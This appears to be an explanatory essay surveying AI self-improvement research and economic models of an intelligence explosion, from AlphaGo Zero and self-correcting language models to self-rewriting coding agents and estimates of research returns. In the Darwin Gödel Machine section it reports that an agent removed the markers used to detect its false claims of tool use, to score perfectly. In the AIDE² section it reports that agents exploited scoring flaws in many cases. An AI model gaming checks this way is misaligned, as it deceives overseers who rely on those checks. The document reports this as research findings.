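Verifiers also miss mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides a model's errors into those its verifier can detect and those it can't. In one simulation, 10.3% of the initial answers had detectable errors and 33.4% had undetectable ones. Correcting the detectable errors also removed some of the others, because what the model learned carried over to them, but the final error rate was still 24.9%. When training on its own output reinforced the model's undetectable errors, the error rate after eight rounds was 29.6%. Better correction helped considerably in both cases, but the error rate remained more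 than half of what it was at the start.

The reply also assumes that the verifier can still check answers as problems get harder, which is true in some fields. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers and give a model the product to factor, a problem that is very hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check. A proof checker can also check a proof that no person would have found. Generating harder problems is most likely to produce fast learning in fields like these.

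AI methods are harder to test, because quick trials on small models can mislead and full-size tests take much longer. Faster tests and more reliable results would both speed up learning, but in this kind of research a developer often has to trade some of one for the other.

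## How far AI systems have improved by correcting themselves

In the board game Go, a computer can test play quickly and reliably by applying the rules to a finished game to see who won. This helped make AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, the closest machine equivalent of a human prodigy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself, without studying human games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48.

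AlphaGo Zero learned Go by combining a search with a neural network that estimated how good each move was and who would win. The search used these estimates to explore 1,600 lines of play in about 0.4 seconds, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move estimates came closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Each cycle brought only a small improvement, as Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), but the program played 4.9 million games in three days.

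Progress slowed in a longer run. A version with a larger network trained for 40 days and reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it passed AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, after 21 days. Master was rated 4,858, so the new program climbed from random play to roughly that level in three weeks and gained only about 330 points in the remaining 19 days.

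People had gained more than that by changing the network's design. In tests by Silver and colleagues, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero could not make such changes itself, because it improved only its weights, while people had fixed the network's layout, the search and the training algorithm.

The rules of Go helped the program a great deal. They specified exactly what position each move would lead to, so the program could look ahead without error, and they determined who won each game. The program's opponent was always equally strong, so the practice never became too easy. An AI system that designs training methods has none of these advantages.

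### Language models that recheck their answers

A language model reviewing its own reasoning usually has no outside check on whether its answer is right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked the models of the time to review and revise their answers without telling them which were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. Some earlier experiments had found improvements, but the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right.

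A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that models could learn to correct their own answers better. Their method, SCoRe, is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers a problem twice and earns extra reward for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. A model trained this way can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so an early stage of the training keeps the first answers close to the original model's while teaching the model to improve the second.

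Before this training, asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for a second attempt at competition mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, a second attempt raised it from 60% to 64.4%. The model improved mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In the error-floor model, the training cut q much more than it raised p. The training needed the correct answers, so the model still depended on a verifier, but only during training.

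Research from 2025 and 2026 has found the same weakness in newer models. Almost every new system in a July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues checks its work against something external, such as a program's output or a search result. The Mirror Loop study, which the survey describes, put models from three companies through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside information. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round increased the amount of change again. The study measured change, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the models left uncorrected.

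Self-review helps with some kinds of work. In a test of nine models translating literature in seven language pairs, revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. Models are also better at rechecking an explicit requirement, such as a word limit, than an open-ended argument. Some reported gains come partly from the second try and extra computing time a model gets when it corrects itself. Comparing it with a model that simply answers again removes that advantage.

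Many current models reason at length before answering and often question their own steps, but this doesn't guarantee useful correction. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that, for reasoning of the same length, wrong answers came with more unproductive self-reflection than right ones. Their survey predates the models released in the autumn of 2026, which may well be better at catching their own mistakes.

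### The gap between producing and checking answers

A model can sometimes learn from its own answers even without a referee, if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues studied this advantage in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had models generate many answers, score them, and train on the ones they scored highly. The possible gain from one round is what they call the generation-verification gap:

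Gap = average quality of the answers the model keeps − average quality of all its answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. When it checks them, it accepts all the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. It keeps 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 57% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, a gap of 17 percentage points. If training on the kept answers works perfectly, the model's accuracy rises from 40% to 57%.

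The next round may bring no improvement. The remaining mistakes are the ones the model failed to detect, and if it hasn't become better at detecting them, it will accept them again. It then keeps everything it writes, and the gap is zero. This example is simpler than a real model, but Song and colleagues found that the gap nearly closed after two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, so the models had fewer distinct answers to choose from.

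Models trained with more compute tended to start with more to gain from checking their own answers. But there was hardly anything to gain on questions of plain fact, since a model that remembers a date wrongly will usually rely on the same faulty memory when it checks.

AlphaGo Zero avoided this trap because its search played much better than its network alone. At the end of the 40-day run, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the network and search together. Progress slowed while the gap was still this large. This kind of learning therefore requires a gap between the learner and a better judge, but the learner must also be able to absorb what the judge finds. A network that answers in one step probably can't store everything that a search through 1,600 lines of play discovers.

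### A model that sets its own problems

Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, is closer to AlphaGo Zero's self-play than most language-model research. Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model invent programming puzzles and solve them. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to find the true output, and the model must predict that output without running the program. In the second kind, the model is given a program's output and must find an input that could produce it. In the third, it writes a program that fits a set of examples.

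The model earns a reward for each correct solution, and another for setting useful puzzles. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the puzzle earns nothing. Otherwise:

Reward for a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

A puzzle that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. The rule rewards the model for inventing puzzles that are hard but solvable, so it has to invent harder ones as it gets better at solving them.

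Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a small programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although the model had practised only on programming puzzles. Larger models gained more. Averaged over both subjects, scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

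The name is a little misleading, because the models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers disagree about whether reward-based training of this kind creates new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. People also chose the types of puzzle, the rewards and the training algorithm, and the model could change none of them. Like AlphaGo Zero, it improved at its tasks without becoming better at designing systems that learn.

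Training of this kind can also make a model worse. Chen and colleagues report that self-play tends to collapse unless developers control which examples are used in training and tie the rewards to something real. The puzzle-setter may end up producing only a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, so the solver runs out of new things to learn. In one coding experiment, the model's score rose and then fell, at times almost to zero, even though a program correctly checked every answer.

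### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other systems leave the model's weights alone and improve the software around it. Their theoretical precursor is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025, tests its changes instead.

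The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a few tools for reading and editing files. The agent attempts some programming tasks, and another model studies the record of its failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make that improvement, and the edited copy attempts the tasks. Working versions go into an archive, from which the system picks the parents of later versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the archive grows into a tree of varied agents. The search can then follow several paths at once, which matters because a poor agent may have excellent descendants. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by how well its descendants do.

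Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and compare them. The language model, the procedure for suggesting improvements and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed the same.

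In a side experiment, the researchers asked for a version of the agent that would stop falsely claiming to have used its tools. One agent cheated by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims, and got a perfect score.

The strongest successor so far is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Its agents get a piece of code and a score, and try to raise the score within a fixed budget. This covers a broader range of work, including training models, writing puzzle-solving algorithms and improving other agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used one agent to rewrite another. Each new version worked on all the tasks, and the system graded its solutions on data the agent had never seen. The system kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far. Every version had the same budget, so none could win just by spending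 more.

In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, an agent its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two other runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The researchers then tried the agents on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which had not been part of the run.

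| Test | Starting agent | Agent after 47 steps | Agent after 85 steps | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

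These are real improvements in an agent's ability to do a kind of AI research, and they carried over to work it had not practised. Much of the gain came from organising the work better. The starting agent included its whole history in every request to the language model, whereas the final agent sent a short summary. This made typical requests about 50 times shorter on two of the tests, which allowed more attempts. The final agent also spread its effort over several approaches, while the starting agent kept refining its best solution so far. On a separate set of tasks, the final agent exploited a flaw in the scoring in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent.

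The run shows no sign of acceleration. The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the last two each took more steps to find than either of the two before them. Outside the programming contests, the agent from step 85 was hardly better than the one from step 47. A single run is too noisy to establish a trend, but if each rewrite had made the next easier to find, the gaps between them should have shrunk.

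Both AI models in the run stayed fixed, and so did the agent that proposed the rewrites. That agent was Weco's human-built product, so the improved agents did not propose the rewrites themselves.

### Savings in Google's own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the clearest measured case of AI making the next AI faster to train. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test measures the result, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for more changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues used it to improve code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made that code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

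This is a loop of method improvement, because Gemini helped to lower the cost of training Gemini. AlphaEvolve needed days of automated experiments to produce code that would normally have taken engineers months.

The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is small. About 69 successive cuts of that size would halve the training time, but there is a limit to how much faster such code can get. The faster code gave Google some spare computing time, which its researchers could use for other experiments, but it did not make Gemini any better at finding the next improvement.

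AlphaEvolve works because a computer can time a program and confirm that its results are correct. Chen and colleagues describe later uses of the same method on encryption and on the layout of code in large data centres, where a computer can make the same checks. They rank the signals that guide self-improvement from the most reliable, such as proof checkers, down to a model's own confidence, and observe that the best results come from the most reliable signals.

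### What proof checkers added in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, too many for anyone to read carefully in a few days. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

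About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, the Xena Project reported in November. A proof checker checks each step of an argument and accepts the argument only if every step follows. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the one in the paper, but they don't have to search the argument for errors. The other 400 or so manuscripts needed human readers. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, which proof checking rules out when the error is within an argument.

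Developers can also improve a model by training it on checked proofs, which won't teach it false mathematics. The model could then attempt harder problems, and the checker would sort the results again. The model never has to judge its own work well, so the gap between producing and checking proofs remains as the model improves.

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields, 53 of which checked their results by running a test, matching a known answer, simulating a result or reproducing a published one. Most subjects lack such checks. Fields such as history, law and economics had almost no loops, although AI models' knowledge of these subjects was about as good as their knowledge of some fields where the loops worked. The number of loops more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the new ones used an expert's judgment or a laboratory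 instrument as the check.

AI research lies between these extremes, because deciding which methods deserve a large experiment takes judgment. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a major conference. All the models rated weak proposals too highly compared with the human reviewers. An automated researcher with this fault would use a lot of its compute on experiments that a good reviewer would reject.

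### Whether any system has become better at improving

A system can produce better and better agents without becoming better at producing them. To test whether it has, researchers need to give an earlier and a later version of the system the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare how much each improves the agent. Three groups ran tests of this kind in 2026.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which people had set in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents could not change. The researchers took procedures that had developed during work on robotics and on predicting which papers a conference would accept, and froze them. They then gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure typically produced no improvement, while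 the developed ones produced a large one.

The improvers had learned methods, such as keeping a record of what they had tried, that carried over to a new subject. But the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, so some of the gain came from correcting the format. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

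Tan and colleagues measured several successive rounds of improvement. Their system can improve a model's training data, its weights or the software around it, and another component revises how the system chooses among these. Liu and colleagues report that in the second round a system with this revision gained 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for one without it. After five rounds the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. The revision helped, but the gains per round shrank in both systems. If the two systems shared their first round, the revised one led by 2.3 points after the second, and its lead grew by only about one point per round over the next three. The comparison leaves out the resources used to make the revisions.

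In what they called an "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues used the agent from step 47 of the AIDE² run to improve agents, and compared it with the human-built product previously used for this. Both started from the same agent and had three runs of 50 steps. The step-47 agent reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the average final grades were nearly identical, at 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built product. With so few runs, the difference in speed could be luck. The researchers consider the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would be too expensive.

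In a November 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues treat such results as evidence about particular settings, not as proof of recursion that keeps accelerating. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go further in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, concluding that current systems consistently level off and that no system in use has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. The Hyperagents experiment is a partial exception to that last claim, since its improvers became better at improving, but only in a laboratory test. No published experiment shows such gains growing over many rounds.

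That could change, because the experiments so far have been short and cheap compared with the work of a large AI company. Hyperagents and AIDE² also kept their language models fixed, so they could only make better use of abilities the models already had. A loop that trained a much better model every few months would not have that limit. Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced work of this kind happens inside the leading companies, and that outsiders see only what those companies publish.

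## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether gains in AI research make further gains easier. Economists have tried to answer the question with historical data, comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

### When growth speeds up

Let A stand for how good AI technology is, measured for example by its algorithmic efficiency. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on A itself:

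Amount added to A per year = k × A^p

Here k sets the overall pace and p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, so it doubles at regular intervals.

Each doubling has to add twice as much as the one before, since going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 2. But A is now twice as large, so progress is 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

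| p | Second doubling | Third | Tenth | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 7.7 years |

At p = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the total time approaches a limit of about 7.7 times the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, A reaches infinity in the equation after about 7.7 years. Solomonoff's equations also reach infinity in a finite time.

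Early data would hardly distinguish these cases. After two doublings, the p = 1.2 path is only about three and a half months ahead of the p = 0.8 path, and measurements of AI progress can easily be off by more than that.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

To estimate p, economists break it down into things they can measure. Ord and several other recent modellers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

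Amount added to A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage by which a fixed team improves the technology each year falls by about 29% every time A doubles.

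If the number of people is fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows. Jones argued that real economies grew steadily because the number of people kept rising.

An AI company could get more researchers without waiting for anyone to be born. Once AI can do all of the research, the amount of research labour is the company's compute, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, A. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

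Amount added to A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So p is now 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates with no extra chips if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which makes p equal to 1.2. Each time A doubles, the company needs about 64% more researchers to maintain the same percentage growth, but it gets 100% more. If β is 0.9, p is 0.8. The company then needs about 144% more researchers but gets only 100% more, so growth slows even though AI does all the work.

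The letter r has two meanings in papers on this subject. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their Forethought analysis, use it for the ratio λ/β, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the two examples, Ord's r would be 1.2 and 0.8, while Forethought's would be 1.4 and about 0.78. The threshold is 1 for both, because each exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the numbers are otherwise not interchangeable. From here on, r means the ratio.

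### What falling research productivity shows

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Sceptics often cite it against an intelligence explosion. It shows that β is greater than 0, but acceleration depends on whether β is greater than λ.

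Semiconductors show why the difference matters. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites means that the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace, or a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the technology, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, but warns that they may be somewhat too high.

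Chips became much harder to improve but still had an r far above 1. People did most of the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers, so progress did not explode. If the chips could have done the research themselves, the growth in research labour would have more than made up for the increasing difficulty, at least until the time needed to build factories limited progress.

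In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought uses an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month to explain what r means for software. The first two papers take two months and double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

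If the doublings take two papers, then three, then four and a half, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, all the later doublings would finish within eight months of the start. Each doubling takes more papers than the last, but progress still speeds up because the number of papers needed grows by half each time, while the number of researchers doubles.

People did the research behind past software, so economists can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Forethought and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collect estimates for several fields, most of them by researchers at Epoch AI:

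| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 | Not given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | Not given |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, which favours acceleration. But of the ranges given, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1, and the estimates are based on rough data. For example, Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, with a median of 1.4, that measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field. If much of their progress came from faster computers, total effort grew by more than the number of researchers did, and the true r is lower.

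Forethought adjusts such estimates by judgment. It raises r twice, each time perhaps twofold, first because better training algorithms combine with better scaffolding and faster ways of running a model, and then because studies of efficiency don't measure entirely new abilities. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made all these discoveries while their computers were improving, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have a fixed number of chips. In a later 2025 analysis, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include values well below 1, so they make an explosion plausible without establishing that it would happen.

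Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Suppose software doubles in the first month after full automation. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about thirtyfold in just under a year, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software, hardware and spending combined. With r at 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series would end within three months.

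Chan and colleagues work out a case between these two. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Developers would then make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. Nobody knows whether r would stay that high once the easier improvements were gone, and it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Forethought argues that this limit is probably some way above the human level. Its reasons are that human abilities vary widely and that developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood.

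### Whether the loop is already strong enough

These estimates of r assume that AI has taken over all of the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the existing feedback loop, in which people still did much of the work, was already strong enough to sustain acceleration.

In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The strength of the loop is the product of its links, so one weak link can hold back the whole loop. Acceleration sustains itself if:

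(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. At that return, research inputs must grow by 1% for every 1% rise in efficiency to keep progress at the same pace.

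Across past models, 1% more training compute went with about 0.065 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability. If 1% more efficiency has the same effect, those 0.065 points must add 1% to research effort for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, so one whole point must add about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

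The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

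Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would come to only about 4% per point. A faster engineer also doesn't speed up the parts of research that depend on experiments. They conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop was getting stronger.

The average over 16 points also doesn't show how much the latest points added. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. With a twofold gain, each would have added about 9%. The average is therefore poor evidence about the newest models, particularly since early language models were almost useless for research.

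The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate, covering all of model development including post-training, has efficiency rising tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and each point has to add only about 7%. If efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5, each point has to add about 18%. The 9% figure falls between these two thresholds, so the calculation is useful for identifying what to measure but gives only a weak answer.

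A loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute that step needs three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, then to about 56. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and even eliminating the step would only double the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

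Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a model like those used for the spread of disease. Its "reproduction number" compares how much a small improvement adds to later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. The improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of self-amplification, and a self-improvement loop could cross the threshold before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

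The threshold can also apply to a whole industry. Suppose an industry has two companies, and an improvement at either one leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and, through published research and shared tools, 0.5 times as much at the other. Each company's own loop is below the threshold, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration. The example fits Hanson's expectation that an industry would speed up together.

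### Efficiency as the likely bottleneck

Jones's equation treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, rejects this because no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of one of the field's best researchers. Its model separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute).

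Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, AI can take on more of the tasks, but a company with enough chips to run 1,000 automated researchers still has 1,000 after they learn a new part of the job. Those 1,000 then have more work to cover.

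In this model, capability and efficiency each have their own r, and both must be above 1. Efficiency has been rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on the growing length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, and it assumes that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

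The paper then tests 200,000 combinations of plausible values for its inputs, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. That figure depends on which values are considered plausible, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower r in 80% of the combinations. The cost of running models may therefore matter more than what they can do, which is the focus of many discussions of AI research.

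The evidence is also weakest for efficiency. One of the paper's sources finds that the compute needed to run a model at a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which excludes improvements that help larger models more, implies that efficiency rose by only about 9% a year. Acceleration occurs in none of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

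The figure of 1.07 could be too low because of how efficiency is measured. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would count as an efficiency gain in the model, since the AI would be doing an existing task better. But the cost of reaching a fixed test score, which is used to measure efficiency, would probably not reflect that gain. The figure could also be too high because the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Researchers disagree about how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute.

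### How long each cycle takes

All the calculations based on Jones's equation assume that an improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a model can't help build its successor until developers have trained it and started using it. Ord shows that this delay changes the most extreme predictions.

In the growth equation with p = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one year if improvements feed back continuously. If the same rule applies only once a year, each year's gain is the square of A at the start of that year. A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite every year.

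However large its finite gains, a system can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it completes infinitely many cycles before then. The cycles must therefore shrink towards zero length, and quickly enough for all of them to fit. Halving the length of each successive cycle is quick enough, as in Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster computers. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so growth with those cycles never reaches infinity. If the cycles shrink quickly enough, even a fixed gain per cycle is enough to reach infinity.

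Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, even when feedback is continuous. Ord's example is a workforce of AI researchers in which each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the workforce's size. The workforce then grows as an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, but it is still finite at every date. Only a narrow range of equations for faster-than-exponential growth has this property when feedback is continuous, but all such growth has it when there is a minimum generation time.

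Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the cycle. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for instance, developers could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Repeating this would keep shortening training runs, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues note that training can currently take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but there is no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

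Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and this seems right. An AI can rewrite its harness in seconds, but these rewrites change only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains, much as the AIDE² agents made little further progress on most tests after step 47. Improving the model itself still requires experiments and training.

A minimum cycle length also limits the benefit of doing more research at once. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, no matter how many researchers the company adds. Developers can raise this limit by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback.

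Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if the generation time had a minimum. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at its usual pace. As AI takes over the research, the generation time shrinks and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

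Capability could grow very quickly in the middle phases. Suppose each cycle improves capability by 50%. With one cycle a year, capability grows by 50% a year. If the cycle shrinks to one month and stays there, capability grows about 130-fold a year, even though the growth rate is no longer rising.

The ceiling could come from the hardware, the type of algorithm, the available training data or some weakness in the first AI. Ord points out that the ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence, so different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

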